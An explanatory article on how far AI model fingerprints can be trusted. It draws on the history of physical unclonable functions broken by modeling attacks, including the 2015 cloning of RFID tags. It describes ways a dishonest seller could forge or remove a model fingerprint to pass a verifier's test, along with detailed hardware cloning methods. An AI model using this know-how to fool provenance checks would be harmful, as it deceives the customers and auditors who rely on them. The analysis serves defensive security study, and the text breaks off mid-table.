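# How much to trust AI model fingerprints, given the history of broken unclonable functions

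## Identifying a chip or a model by its answers

A model fingerprint is any feature of an AI model's outputs that someone uses to identify which model produced an output, or which earlier model a new one derives from. The feature may be natural, like a habit of phrasing, or the developer may have added it. In the early 2000s, chip designers took up the similar problem of telling apart chips of identical design. They turned to physical unclonable functions (PUFs), devices whose responses depend on random manufacturing differences that nobody can deliberately reproduce. Attackers repeatedly imitated PUFs in software using only collected responses, although promoters had described PUFs as impossible to copy. Model fingerprinting also relies on comparing responses, often where someone has a motive to cheat.

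Sometimes the question is whether a product runs on someone else's model. On 2 September 2026 the Saudi state-backed company HUMAIN released HUMAIN M3 as a "100% Saudi Model". Commenters noticed that its size, 428 billion parameters with 23 billion active at a time, exactly matched that of MiniMax M3, a Chinese model. Sultan Alfaifi, who had announced the release, then confirmed that HUMAIN had built on MiniMax's work. *中国模型，全球底座* (虎嗅网, 2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, describes this case and that of Rakuten AI 3.0, a Japanese model whose configuration file referred to DeepSeek. Building on another developer's model isn't necessarily theft, since several Chinese developers license their models for commercial reuse. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that prominent US developers also build products on Chinese models.

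A configuration file helps only when the company publishes the model. Customers who use a hosted model through an API, the interface for sending it prompts, have black-box access, meaning they can see inputs and outputs but not the weights. A seller could therefore advertise a premium model and run a cheaper one. *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (Zhang, Li and Wang, 2026) examines this fraud. Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models, alleged another kind of substitution, in which its Chinese rivals Moonshot and DeepSeek sent customers' prompts to Claude and passed off the answers as their own, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* (2026). In other cases, a teacher or an editor has only a finished text, with no service to query, and wants to know whether a particular model wrote it.

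### Enrolment and the match threshold

*Physical Unclonable Functions and Applications* (Herder, Yu and colleagues, 2014) describes the usual procedure for chips. After manufacture, the operator of a server sends the new chip a series of inputs, called challenges, and stores each one with the chip's response as a challenge-response pair. This step is called enrolment. The chip then goes to its user. When the user later asks for access, the server sends one of the stored challenges, compares the new response with the stored one, and deletes the pair. *A Survey on Lightweight Entity Authentication with Strong PUFs* (Delvaux, Peeters and colleagues) explains that an eavesdropper could replay an old response if pairs were reused. Each pair therefore works only once, and the number of stored pairs limits the number of authentications.

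A fresh response rarely matches the stored one exactly. Temperature, supply voltage and electrical noise flip some of the bits, typically 1 to 15 per cent according to Delvaux and colleagues, so the server accepts any response that differs by no more than a set number of bits, called the match threshold. In a 256-bit example from Herder and colleagues, responses from different chips differed in about 128 bits, the number expected by chance, while repeated responses from the same chip differed in about 26, or 10 per cent. If each bit varied independently, a threshold of 64 would be about eight standard deviations from either average, and without an attacker the server would practically never accept the wrong chip or reject the right one.

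The calculation covers only accidental matches, not deliberate imitation. At the same threshold, a program that predicted each bit with 80 per cent accuracy would get about 51 of the 256 bits wrong and would usually pass. Herder and colleagues observe that an imitation can be less accurate when the protocol has to tolerate more noise.

Tests of language models follow the same outline. Zhang and colleagues define a black-box test in which the verifier (whoever runs the test) draws a set of queries, collects the service's responses, and applies a rule that returns a match or no match. Enrolment means finding out beforehand how the genuine model responds. The verifier pays for each query, so the set tends to be small.

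The matching rule can be strict or lenient. The Instructional Fingerprinting scheme uses eight queries that share one secret reply, and *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) counts a match if that reply appears in any of the eight answers. Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025), in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, describe a range of rules for comparing text, from the strictest, which requires the answer to begin with the exact string the owner expects, to the most lenient, which accepts a keyword anywhere in it. More lenient rules catch more disguised copies but also match more unrelated models.

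### Strong and weak PUFs

People identified objects by their random flaws before they used the method on chips. Herder and colleagues recall a Cold War proposal to spray nuclear weapons with a thin coat of light-reflecting particles. Inspectors would light the coat from several angles, record the interference patterns, and compare them with the patterns at a later inspection. A silicon PUF relies on manufacturing variation instead of particles. In the arbiter PUF, the best-known design, two signals race through the circuit and the response bit records which one arrived first.

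Rührmair, Sehnke and colleagues (2010), in *Modeling Attacks on Physical Unclonable Functions*, define a strong PUF as a disordered physical system with complex behaviour and very many possible challenges. They set three requirements:

- No physical copy: nobody, including the original manufacturer, can make a second device that responds indistinguishably.
- No full read-out: even with unrestricted access for days or weeks, nobody can record all the challenge-response pairs.
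- No numerical prediction: somebody who knows many pairs still finds it difficult to compute the response to a randomly chosen new challenge.

The word "unclonable" best fits the claim that a chip can't be physically copied, and the limits of manufacturing give good reason to believe that claim. Reading out every response is also impractical, since a chip with 64-bit challenges that answered a million of them a second would take more than half a million years to get through them all. But neither argument shows that the responses are hard to predict. They all come from a small area of silicon with a limited number of circuit elements, and Delvaux and colleagues regard strong correlations among them as unavoidable. In a modeling attack, the attacker uses collected challenge-response pairs to train a program that learns these correlations and predicts the other responses, which requires neither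 a duplicate chip nor a complete table.

A weak PUF has few challenges, perhaps only one. A standard example is the state of a memory array at power-up, when tiny mismatches between transistors tip each cell towards 0 or 1. The chip turns this pattern into a secret key and keeps it inside, because anyone who learned the response could impersonate the chip. "Weak" and "strong" refer to the number of challenges, not the level of security. A purely numerical modeling attack doesn't work on a weak PUF with a single hidden response. But anyone who can query a strong PUF, or eavesdrop on someone else's queries, can freely collect its challenge-response pairs. Users of a language model's API can collect its answers about as freely.

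### Four kinds of model fingerprint

The term "model fingerprinting" has narrower and broader meanings. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, uses it only for methods that identify the model itself and treats text watermarking separately. The broader meaning covers every method that links an output to a model, and these methods fall into four main kinds.

The most direct fingerprint is a question to which only the fingerprinted model gives a particular answer. A developer can train such question-and-answer pairs into the model. One scheme uses 1,024 of them, and its designers give the example "What is the official language of Germany?" with the reply "Deutsch". A developer can also find such pairs without changing the model. Nasery and colleagues describe methods that search for a string of odd-looking characters to add to a prompt so that only that model produces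 a chosen number.

Style classifiers identify a model by how it writes. The verifier collects answers from many models and trains a program to recognise which model wrote a given answer, sometimes using revealing prompts such as "Which model is this?". Another method uses no classifier and instead tests statistically whether a service's answers come from the same source as a set of reference answers. Neither method needs the developer's cooperation. However, a classifier can only choose from a fixed list of models, which Nasery and colleagues consider a serious limitation when new models keep appearing.

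A watermark is a statistical pattern that a provider deliberately puts into generated text or images and that a detector finds with a key. In text, the provider usually does this by biasing the choice among possible next words. The detector has to combine evidence from a whole passage because a single word is not enough. Some model owners confine the pattern to answers on certain subjects, such as medicine, and use it to recognise copies of their model.

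A model's signature comes from the mathematics of its final layer. A language model gives a score to every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, but it computes those scores from a much shorter list of internal numbers, so most combinations of scores can never occur. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) shows that the possible combinations lie on the surface of a high-dimensional ellipse, and that each model has its own ellipse. A verifier who knows the ellipse can check a single generation step without seeing the prompt. The check requires logprobs, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to possible next tokens, and ordinary text does not include them. Unlike a digital signature, which its owner makes with a secret key, a model's signature is a by-product of its architecture and weights.

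### Removal, forgery and false accusation

People attack fingerprints for opposite reasons. A remover wants the fingerprinted model to fail the fingerprint test. Nasery and colleagues study a remover who hosts the model, holds its weights (white-box access), and sells access without the owner's permission. The host knows how the fingerprinting scheme works but not the owner's secret choices, and has to keep the answers good enough for paying customers.

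A forger tries to make something else pass as the fingerprinted model, an attack many papers call spoofing. In the work of Zhang and colleagues, for example, a dishonest seller adjusts a weak model until it passes the test for a strong one.

A false accuser tampers with the test to make an innocent party's model look like a copy, whereas the remover and the forger tamper with the chip or model being tested.

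An attacker can defeat a model fingerprint by removing it or by forging it. Removal causes missed matches, but any remaining matches are as reliable as before. Forgery makes a match worthless as proof, even when it is genuine. Resistance to one attack is little evidence of resistance to the other. A maker's label woven into a coat's lining, for example, may be impossible to remove without ruining the coat, but any competent weaver may be able to copy it. Much of the literature uses "robust" to mean that a fingerprint survives changes to the model, which is a claim about removal alone.

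*False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a dispute over model theft with an accuser, a suspect and a judge. The judge runs the accuser's test inputs through the suspect's model, counts how often the telltale output appears, and upholds the claim if the share exceeds a threshold. The judge could set the threshold by training several independent models and taking their highest score, but this threshold is low, so false claims succeed easily. The judge could instead make several copies of the accuser's model and use their lowest score, but then a thief who alters a stolen model slightly may escape. Averaging the scores of both groups gives a compromise.

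Liu and colleagues also require the accuser to deposit a timestamped commitment, a sealed cryptographic record of the model and the test inputs, before the suspect's model exists. This stops anyone from inventing a claim afterwards. But in their experiments, dishonest accusers still made successful false claims under every scheme tested, including claims against a commercial image-recognition service from Amazon. These accusers had no access to the suspects' models, only data resembling what those models had trained on. The schemes relied on independently trained models not giving the telltale outputs, but in these experiments they did. The experiments used image classifiers, so the success rates do not carry over to language models, but the incentive to make false claims is still there.

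*AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers disputed a US claim that Moonshot had distilled its Kimi K3 model, or trained it on the outputs of another developer's model, because evidence was lacking. The claim is therefore unproved, but not refuted. A test that could settle such a dispute would have to be reliable even if the accuser or the suspect were dishonest.

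### The four parts of a security claim

Calling a fingerprint secure means very little unless one specifies what counts as a break, what the attacker can see, what the designer assumes is hard, and what happens if a break occurs.

Rührmair and colleagues define a break of a strong PUF as a program that predicts the responses to arbitrary challenges with high probability. In their account, the attacker sees some of the challenge-response pairs, either by eavesdropping or by holding the chip for a while, and the designer assumes that nobody can work out the remaining responses from those pairs. If somebody does, the program can impersonate the chip and its author can distribute unlimited copies, which defeats every identification protocol that depends on that PUF.

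It is prudent to assume that the attacker knows a lot about the scheme. Zhang and colleagues assume that the forger knows the verifier's method and the general kind of query, but not the exact queries. They cite Kerckhoffs's principle, the rule in cryptography that security should not depend on keeping the method secret, and add that an audit must be public for others to check it. A fingerprint that has survived only routine retraining and prompt changes has not yet been tested against an adaptive attacker, who knows the scheme and designs the attack against it.

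Finlayson and colleagues consider a signature broken if someone without direct access to the model's parameters can produce a new output that passes the check. The attacker sees logprobs through the API. The scheme assumes that nobody can produce new points on the ellipse without first reconstructing it. Reconstructing it is impractical for large models with current methods. Finlayson and colleagues know of no shortcut but cannot rule one out, so they write "forgery resistance" rather than "unforgeability". If someone found a shortcut, a valid signature would no longer show that the model had produced the output.

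## Arbiter PUFs and the 2010 modeling attacks

In *Delay-Based Circuit Authentication With Application to Key Cards* (2002), Gassend, Clarke and colleagues proposed a key card that a server recognises by the signal delays inside its chip. They argued that the card would be secure because an accurate timing model of the circuit is hard to create. In *Extracting Secret Keys from Integrated Circuits* (2004), Lim built a software model accurate enough to impersonate an arbiter PUF. In 2010, Rührmair and colleagues extended the attack to designs meant to resist it and measured how much more effort it took as the designs became more complex.

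### A race between two signals

In an arbiter PUF, two signals start at the same moment and race along parallel paths through a row of k switches, called stages. The challenge has one bit for each stage. The signals go straight through if the bit is 0 and swap paths if it is 1. At the end of the row, a small circuit called the arbiter outputs 0 or 1 depending on which signal arrived first. A circuit with 64 stages has 2⁶⁴ possible challenges, and each one sends the signals along a different pair of routes.

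The designer makes the two paths as alike as possible, so that only tiny manufacturing differences in the wires and transistors decide the race. This is hard. The arbiter on Lim's test chips was so biased towards one side that only about 10 per cent of the responses were 1s, and Lim had to hold 12 of the 64 challenge bits constant to bring the share close to half. The chips could still be told apart, because two chips gave different responses to about 23 per cent of challenges on average, while changes in temperature and voltage altered at most 4.82 per cent of one chip's responses.

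### From path delays to k + 1 numbers

The linear delay model assumes that a signal's total delay is the sum of its delays in the individual stages. The response depends only on the gap between the two signals, so let Δ be the delay of the signal on the upper path minus the delay of the signal on the lower path. A straight stage adds a fixed amount u to the gap. A crossed stage first reverses the sign of the gap, because the signals trade places, and then adds a different fixed amount v. If c stands for +1 when the stage is straight and −1 when it is crossed, one formula covers both cases:

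Δ after stage i = cᵢ × (Δ before stage i) + αᵢcᵢ + βᵢ

Here αᵢ = (uᵢ − vᵢ)/2 and βᵢ = (uᵢ + vᵢ)/2. Applying the formula twice gives the gap at the end of a two-stage circuit:

Δ = α₁c₁c₂ + (α₂ + β₁)c₂ + β₂

Each term is now a number that belongs to the chip, multiplied by a number that anyone can work out from the challenge. The same separation works for any number of stages. Let Φᵢ be the product of all the c values from stage i to the last stage, which is +1 if the signals cross an even number of times from there on and −1 if they cross an odd number of times. Add a final entry Φₖ₊₁ = 1 for the term that has no c in it. The chip's numbers are then w₁ = α₁, wᵢ = αᵢ + βᵢ₋₁ for the stages in between, and wₖ₊₁ = βₖ, and the whole circuit reduces to

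response = sign(w·Φ) = sign(w₁Φ₁ + w₂Φ₂ + … + wₖ₊₁Φₖ₊₁)

where a positive sum means one response bit and a negative sum the other.

Suppose stage 1 adds 3 picoseconds when straight and −1 when crossed, while stage 2 adds −2 when straight and 4 when crossed. Then w = (2, −2, 1). Under the challenge 01, the signals go straight through stage 1, which leaves a gap of 3. They cross in stage 2, which turns the 3 into −3 and adds 4, so the final gap is 1. The formula gives the same result, since Φ = (−1, −1, 1) and w·Φ = −2 + 2 + 1 = 1.

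A 64-stage circuit has 256 path delays, four for each stage, but they affect the responses only through 65 sums. Anyone with good estimates of those sums can predict the response to nearly all of the 2⁶⁴ challenges.

### Physical and numerical unclonability

Lim gave good reasons why nobody could duplicate the chip. Two chips from the same production line and position on the wafer still differ measurably, so a counterfeiter would have to make a huge number of chips and test each one, hoping for a match. Measuring the delays with a probe is little better, because the probe changes the delays and inserting it may damage the wires above.

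A modeling attack avoids both obstacles. The attacker doesn't measure any delays and needs only a set of numbers that gives the right signs. These need not be the chip's true numbers, because many different sets can produce almost the same behaviour, as Rührmair and Sölter point out in *PUF Modeling Attacks* (2014). For instance, doubling every entry of w changes no response.

Manufacturing randomness makes the chip physically unclonable, but if the circuit merely adds its random parts together, a program can still predict its responses. Rührmair and Sölter note that this program is simple enough to run on a small circuit inside a counterfeit smartcard. Secret weights give a language model similarly limited protection. They stop others from duplicating the model, but a forger needs only outputs that pass the verifier's test.

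Lim trained a support vector machine, a standard classification program, on pairs from one of the test chips. With more than 5,000 pairs, its error rate settled at 3.55 per cent, below the 4.82 per cent of responses that changed on a genuine chip between extremes of temperature and voltage. A server that tolerated enough errors to accept the chip in all conditions would therefore also accept the program. The attack did less well on an FPGA, a chip whose logic users can reconfigure. The program got 3.3 per cent of the FPGA's responses wrong, more than the roughly 1 per cent on which two different FPGAs disagreed. The FPGA's switches were made from lookup tables whose delays didn't simply add up, as the linear model assumed. When Lim rebuilt the switches from components that fitted the model better, the error fell to 0.61 per cent, still above the 0.3 per cent caused by changing conditions.

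### Learning the numbers from responses

For the basic arbiter PUF, Rührmair and colleagues got their best results with logistic regression, a standard statistical method. It starts from a guess at w, converts w·Φ into a probability that the response is 1, and adjusts w step by step until the observed responses are as likely as possible. Geometrically, each challenge-response pair gives the side of a flat boundary that one point lies on, and the program looks for the boundary that puts every point on the correct side.

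All of the 2010 results came from simulated chips. The researchers drew the delays at random from a normal distribution, calculated responses with the linear delay model, and tested each trained program on 10,000 new pairs. On one core of an ordinary desktop computer, the program reached 95 per cent accuracy for a 64-stage PUF from 640 pairs in 0.01 seconds, and 99 per cent from 2,555 pairs in 0.13 seconds. The 95 per cent target was roughly the share of responses that a real 64-stage chip repeats when its temperature shifts by 45°C. A chip that answers a million challenges a second would give out 2,555 pairs in under three milliseconds.

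From these experiments they derived a rule of thumb for the number of pairs N that an attacker needs to reach an error rate ε:

N ≈ 0.5 × (k + 1)/ε

For k = 64, the rule gives 0.5 × 65/0.05 = 650 pairs at 5 per cent error, close to the measured 640. At 1 per cent error it gives 3,250, about a quarter more than the measured 2,555, and at 0.1 per cent it gives 32,500, when the measured number was 18,050. A designer who used the rule to decide how many pairs a chip could safely reveal would therefore set the limit too high.

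The rule also shows why a longer circuit is a poor defence. Going from 64 to 128 stages squares the number of possible challenges but only roughly doubles the number of pairs the attacker needs. In the experiments, reaching 99 per cent accuracy on 128 stages took 5,570 pairs and half a second.

### The XOR defence

Designers had already proposed a stronger circuit, the XOR arbiter PUF. It sends the same challenge to several arbiter PUFs and combines their output bits with XOR, which outputs 1 if an odd number of the bits are 1 and 0 otherwise. The attacker sees only the combined bit and cannot tell from a wrong prediction which arbiter caused it.

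The flat boundary is now gone. Restoring it would take a far larger set of numbers, about 83 million for six arbiters of 64 stages each. Rührmair and colleagues instead fitted the curved boundary directly. Since the combined response is the sign of the product of the individual sums, six arbiters still have only 6 × 65 = 390 unknown numbers. But the search for those numbers can now get stuck at a poor solution, and the attacker then has to start again from a new random guess. The measured cost of reaching 99 per cent accuracy on simulated chips rose steeply:

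| Arbiters combined | Pairs, 64 stages | Time, 64 stages | Pairs, 128 stages | Time, 128 stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12,000 | 3 min 42 s | 24,000 | 2 h 52 min |
| 5 | 80,000 | 2 h 8 min | 500,000 | 16 h 36 min |
| 6 | 200,000 | 31 h 1 min | no result | no result |

Extra pairs can reduce computing time because fewer attempts fail. With four arbiters of 128 stages, 0.6 per cent of attempts succeeded on 24,000 pairs, 12.4 per cent on 50,000 and all of them on 200,000. The researchers estimated that the expected number of restarts grows with (k + 1)ˡ/(N × l!), where k is the number of stages, N the number of pairs and l the number of arbiters. Because l is an exponent, they concluded that computing time grows faster than any fixed power of the number of arbiters. The number of pairs that a successful search needs for a given accuracy grows only in proportion to l.

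A designer can't keep adding arbiters indefinitely, because each one is noisy and a single flipped bit flips the combined response. If every arbiter's bit flipped independently 5 per cent of the time, the XOR of eight would flip about 28 per cent of the time. The server would have to tolerate more errors, so a less accurate imitation would pass. Rührmair and colleagues knew of no way to raise the attacker's effort exponentially without making the responses exponentially less stable.

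They found a compromise in adding stages, which makes the attack harder without making the responses less stable. With l arbiters, the effort grows roughly as the l-th power of the number of stages. They judged that manufacturers could build eight arbiters of 512 stages each, and that their own methods couldn't break such a PUF. Rührmair and Sölter described a race between circuit designers and attackers, and acknowledged that this estimate might be too optimistic. *Combined Modeling and Side Channel Attacks* reports successful attacks on a related design with up to nine arbiters, using extra information that leaks from the chip's physical behaviour. In 2015, an attack on RFID tags overcame the protection that XOR had provided.

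Such an estimate depends on the methods and data that attackers have at the time. According to *Cross-Layer Roots of Trust* (2026), neural networks later modeled several of the harder arbiter designs from fewer pairs and at larger sizes than earlier attacks had managed. *Unified Framework for Qualifying Security Boundary of PUFs Against Machine Learning Attacks* (2026) observes that an attack's accuracy stays near 50 per cent, no better than guessing, until the number of pairs passes a threshold. An attack that stops just short of that threshold can therefore make a vulnerable device look secure.

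### Other ways to complicate the circuit

Lim had proposed a different remedy, the feed-forward arbiter PUF, in which extra arbiters partway along the row set some of the later switches. The attacker can't see the outputs of these arbiters, and the PUF can no longer be described by the differentiable model that logistic regression needs. The extra arbiters also made the chip less reliable, roughly doubling the share of responses that changed with temperature, to 9.84 per cent.

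Rührmair and colleagues attacked this design with evolution strategies. The method keeps a population of candidate delay sets, alters them at random, and retains those that best reproduce the known responses. It needs only a way to calculate responses from a guess, and designers of electrical PUFs can hardly avoid providing one. On a simulated PUF with 64 stages and eight feed-forward loops, the best of 40 runs reached 99.5 per cent accuracy from 50,000 pairs, and each run took 47 minutes. Many runs did much worse. In a separate test with six loops, only 42.5 per cent of runs reached 90 per cent accuracy, but an attacker needs only one to succeed.

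The lightweight secure PUF resembles the XOR arbiter PUF but gives each arbiter a different version of the challenge, which made it harder to model. Modeling one with five arbiters of 128 stages took a million challenge-response pairs and 267 days of computing on a single core, although the work divides easily among many cores.

### Internal randomness and security

A PUF's security depends on how its circuit combines its random parts, as well as on how much randomness it contains. Rührmair and colleagues illustrate this with an XOR arbiter PUF that has eight arbiters of 256 stages. It has 8 × 256 = 2,048 stages in total, and so the same internal randomness as a plain arbiter PUF with 2,048 stages. By their rule of thumb, an attacker could learn the plain one to 99 per cent accuracy from about 102,000 challenge-response pairs. Learning the XOR version would take vastly more computing. The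 researchers compare this to a cipher, whose strength also depends on more than the randomness of its key.

The same caution applies to statistical tests of the responses. A plain arbiter PUF can produce responses that are evenly split between 0s and 1s and differ clearly from chip to chip, but are still easy to predict.

### The 2013 tests on real chips

The simulated attacks assumed the same delay model that had generated their data, so they didn't show how well the method would work on real chips. Rührmair, Sölter and colleagues supplied much of the missing evidence in *PUF Modeling Attacks on Simulated and Silicon Data* (2013). They collected 200,000 pairs from each of ten arbiter PUFs on FPGAs and ten on custom-made chips, all with 64 stages. On both kinds of chip, 650 pairs gave more than 95 per cent accuracy, practically the same as in simulation. Passing 99 per cent took 6,500 pairs,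 compared with 2,555 in simulation, because real circuits deviate slightly from the linear model, but training still took less than a second.

The attack also worked on hardware data from XOR PUFs with five arbiters. It needed 78,000 pairs, and training took 39 minutes for the FPGA data and 18 minutes for the custom chips. The attack failed on six arbiters with the data available, and the researchers estimated that it would need about 700,000 pairs, compared with 200,000 in simulation.

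These programs predicted a chip's responses better than the chip could repeat them. When the supply voltage varied by 5 per cent in either direction, the FPGA circuits reproduced 95.13 per cent of their responses and the custom chips 96.82 per cent. The attackers had an advantage because they measured at a steady room temperature, put each challenge to the chip five times and took the majority answer. Somebody who holds the chip for a while can do the same, but an eavesdropper has to work with noisy responses because the server uses each challenge only once. The simulations suggest that noise makes the attack harder but doesn't stop it. With a tenth of the training responses deliberately flipped, 200,000 pairs still gave an average accuracy of nearly 94 per cent on four arbiters of 128 stages.

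### PUFs that the attack did not reach

In both 2010 and 2013 the researchers rejected the conclusion that all strong PUFs are insecure. They called the largest XOR designs promising, along with optical PUFs, which scatter light through a disordered material. They also pointed to memory-like PUFs, which are slow to read and take up a lot of space, but whose responses are all independent, so known pairs give no information about the rest.

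A controlled PUF surrounds a strong PUF with logic that restricts the challenges and processes the responses before they leave the chip. If that logic applies a secure one-way hash, which is easy to compute but impractical to reverse, an attacker who sees only the outputs has nothing useful to train on. However, the chip must correct all the noise in the PUF's responses before hashing them, since one wrong bit changes the whole output, and the scheme now relies on the hash as well as the PUF. An attacker who can probe the signals between the PUF and the logic can still collect the raw challenge-response pairs and model them.

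Weak PUFs mostly escape modeling attacks because their few responses stay inside the chip. The exception is a weak PUF built from a strong one, which is vulnerable if the attacker can collect many of the strong PUF's internal responses before learning which challenges produce the key. Rührmair and Sölter caution that weak PUFs aren't necessarily safer overall. An attacker who can probe a memory cell before the chip stores its value may get the key without modeling anything, and by 2014 other researchers had reported ways to physically clone certain weak PUFs.

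## The cloned RFID tags of 2015

In *The Gap Between Promise and Reality* (September 2015), Becker reported cloning a PUF product that was already on sale, a radio-frequency identification (RFID) tag. The tag is a cheap chip with an antenna that a reader or a phone can query from a few centimetres away. Earlier modeling attacks had worked on simulations and on chips that researchers controlled.

### Tags promoted as impossible to clone

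A basic RFID tag only stores data, which a counterfeiter can copy onto another tag. PUF tags were supposed to prevent this. The Californian company Verayo launched one in 2008. According to SecureIDNews' *Start-up claims to have developed ‘unclonable’ chip* (2008), it argued that even the manufacturer would find a chip's variations "impossible to model or duplicate". MIT Technology Review's *Forgery-Proof RFID Tag* (2008) said this was because a forger would have to predict 16 billion billion results, about one for each possible 64-bit challenge, to be sure of simulating a single tag. But Lim had already shown that someone who knows 65 sums can predict nearly all the responses of a plain 64-stage arbiter PUF.

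*"Fingerprinting" chips to fight counterfeiting* (Matheson, 2015) reports that Verayo had sold more than 40 million chips by May 2015, some of them in labels on Canon camera boxes in China. Becker did not name the company that sold the cloned tags or the separate company that made their PUF chips, so Verayo's statements show how the industry promoted such tags, but not what this seller promised.

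Becker's tags included stickers that cost a few cents each in bulk and could go on medicines and luxury goods to expose counterfeits. The seller also supplied sample smartcards and wristbands, whose brand names suggested payment and access control, and a label with a loyalty scheme's brand for use on metal surfaces.

### The 4-way PUF and the offline check

Each tag contained one arbiter PUF with 64 stages and used it four times for every response bit. The reader sent a 64-bit master challenge, which a small circuit on the tag expanded into a series of challenges. A second circuit shuffled the bits of each challenge in four ways. The tag ran the PUF on the four versions in turn and combined the results with XOR into one response bit. One master challenge produced 256 response bits.

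This design, a 4-way PUF, imitates an XOR arbiter PUF with four arbiters but needs only one row of switches. An attacker also has less to learn, because the 4-way PUF has 65 unknown numbers instead of the 260 in four separate arbiters.

The usual way of checking a PUF requires a database of stored challenge-response pairs, so a pharmacist would need an up-to-date database covering every tag, or an internet connection. The tags avoided this with an offline check that relied on arbiter PUFs being easy to model. Before sale, the manufacturer worked out each PUF's internal delays and stored them, encrypted, on the tag. Becker didn't know how the manufacturer had worked out the delays, but suggested that it could have read the arbiter's bits before the XOR, in which case a few hundred bits would be enough.

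To check a tag, the reader fetched the encrypted delays and decrypted them with a secret key. It then sent a random challenge, calculated the PUF's expected response, and accepted the tag if the actual response differed by no more than a set number of bits. The tag needed neither the key nor an encryption circuit.

But the decrypted delays were a complete software model of the PUF, so anyone trusted to check a tag offline could also clone it in software. A thief who extracted the key from a reader could do the same for every tag that used that key. The offline check required the manufacturer to make a software copy of each tag, although the slides for Becker's conference talk list "Unclonable – even by the manufacturer!" among the promises made for PUFs.

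The tags also supported an online check, in which a trusted server decrypted the delays and calculated the response. This leaves fewer places to steal the key from, but whoever runs the server can clone the tags. The MIT AI Hardware Program (2026) still describes storing secret fingerprint data on a third party's server as a vulnerability, and reports a manufacturing method that avoids it. An AI developer takes a similar risk by giving an outside verifier the secret questions and answers that identify its model, because the verifier could train another model to give the same answers.

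### Four exchanges and a $25 emulator

The attack itself used only the tags' responses, but Becker first had to discover how the circuit worked, because its makers had not published the design. The RFID company had supplied test software that calculated the expected responses, and Becker recovered the whole design by analysing this software, without opening a chip.

Becker then applied logistic regression, the method that Rührmair and colleagues had used in 2010. Four runs of the protocol supplied 1,024 response bits in 172 milliseconds. After about 40 seconds of computing on a laptop, the program predicted new responses with an average accuracy of 85.8 per cent. The attack succeeded on all ten tags that Becker tested.

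To make a working clone, Becker put the learned delays into a programmable smartcard emulator that cost less than $25. The emulator could use any tag's identification number, which most commercial cards and tags can't do, and it calculated responses quickly enough to avoid a timeout. The company's test software accepted the clone as a genuine tag.

An attacker would have to hold a reader or a suitable phone within about five centimetres of a tag for a fifth of a second. Becker confirmed that a reader could query a smartcard-format tag inside a wallet in the back pocket of someone's jeans.

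The clone passed the company's own test, but Becker did not try it on a working payment terminal or door lock, which might have had other safeguards. An emulator also costs $25, which makes it more practical for opening a door than for labelling a box of counterfeit pills. Still, the clone defeated the PUF that the tags relied on to prove they were genuine.

Becker didn't find this result surprising. Five years earlier, Rührmair and colleagues had modeled simulated XOR PUFs with four separate arbiters, a stronger design than the one in these tags.

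### Why 85.8 per cent accuracy was enough

On average, a genuine tag repeated only 87.5 per cent of its own responses, so about 32 bits of a 256-bit response would change from one reading to the next. Becker's program would get about 36 wrong. If the bits varied independently, each number would typically vary by about five between responses. A threshold strict enough to reject most clones would therefore also reject many genuine tags.

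The actual check was looser still, because it compared the tag's response with the manufacturer's model, which was stored on the tag, instead of with an earlier response. Genuine tags differed from that model on about 20 per cent of bits. So did the emulator, even though Becker had rounded the delays to five-bit numbers to speed up the calculation. With 16-bit numbers, Becker's model was more accurate than the manufacturer's.

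Combining four noisy results with XOR made the tags' responses less stable. The verifier had to allow some errors so that genuine tags would pass, so a forger could make just as many.

Verayo's system also tolerated some errors. Matheson reports that it accepted a tag if at least 96 of 128 bits matched, so a program that predicted each bit with 80 per cent accuracy would usually pass. Fingerprint tests for language models need some tolerance too, since a model whose words are picked partly at random can give different answers to the same prompt.

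### What unstable responses reveal

Becker then showed, with a second attack, that even a proper XOR arbiter PUF, made from many separate arbiters, would not have protected the tags. The attack used the noise in the responses as information. Designers had widely believed that enough arbiters would stop a modeling attack.

A response bit shows which signal won the race, but not by how much. Noise slightly alters the gap between the signals on every run. If it typically shifts the gap by one picosecond, a signal that normally wins by ten picoseconds will win practically every time, but one that normally wins by 0.2 picoseconds will lose about 42 per cent of the time. An attacker who repeats a challenge and sees the response change therefore learns that the race was close.

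Rührmair and colleagues had mentioned this possibility in 2010 but had not used it. Delvaux and Verbauwhede (2013), in *Fault Injection Modeling Attacks on 65nm Arbiter and RO Sum PUFs*, described unstable responses as a side channel, meaning an unintended source of information about a device's internal workings. Their earlier method could calculate the delays of a single arbiter PUF, but it required knowing how stable that arbiter's own bits were, and an attacker on an XOR PUF sees only the combined bit.

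Becker's solution relied on one unstable arbiter being enough to make the combined response unstable. Suppose an XOR PUF has four arbiters, each unstable on 10 per cent of challenges. A perfect model of the first arbiter helps to predict when the combined response is unstable, even though it can't predict the combined bit any better than a coin toss, because the other three bits are unknown. The combined response is always unstable when the first arbiter is, but when the first arbiter is stable, the combined response is unstable only if at least one of the other three is, which happens about 27 per cent of the time.

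An attacker can use this difference to learn one arbiter at a time. Becker's program generated sets of delays for a single arbiter, calculated which challenges should produce close races under each set, and compared these with the challenges that had given unstable responses. It then kept the best sets and altered them at random, as in the evolution strategies of 2010. Instability from the other arbiters only added noise to this search. For eight arbiters of 128 stages, each search had to find 129 delay numbers and one threshold for what counted as a close race, whereas the earlier attack had to find all 1,032 delay numbers together.

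The method works whether the arbiters receive different challenges or all receive the same one. If the challenges differ, the attacker chooses an arbiter by using that arbiter's version of them. If they are identical, separate searches tend to find different arbiters, so the attacker repeats the search until few or none are missing. An ordinary modeling attack can find the last few.

### Eight, 16 and 32 arbiters

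Becker tested the attack on simulated XOR PUFs with 128 stages, giving each arbiter different challenges. The results are averages of ten attacks, or three for the largest PUF, and each attack ran on 16 processor cores:

| Arbiters combined | Pairs used | Responses the PUF repeated | Accuracy of the model | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 150,000 | 92.5% | 97.6% | 1.8 h |
| 8 | 300,000 | 86.2% | 95.3% | 3.3 h |
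| 16 | 500,000 | 76.0% | 90.8% | 30.5 h |
| 32 | 2,000,000 | 63.7% | 83.6% | 60 h |

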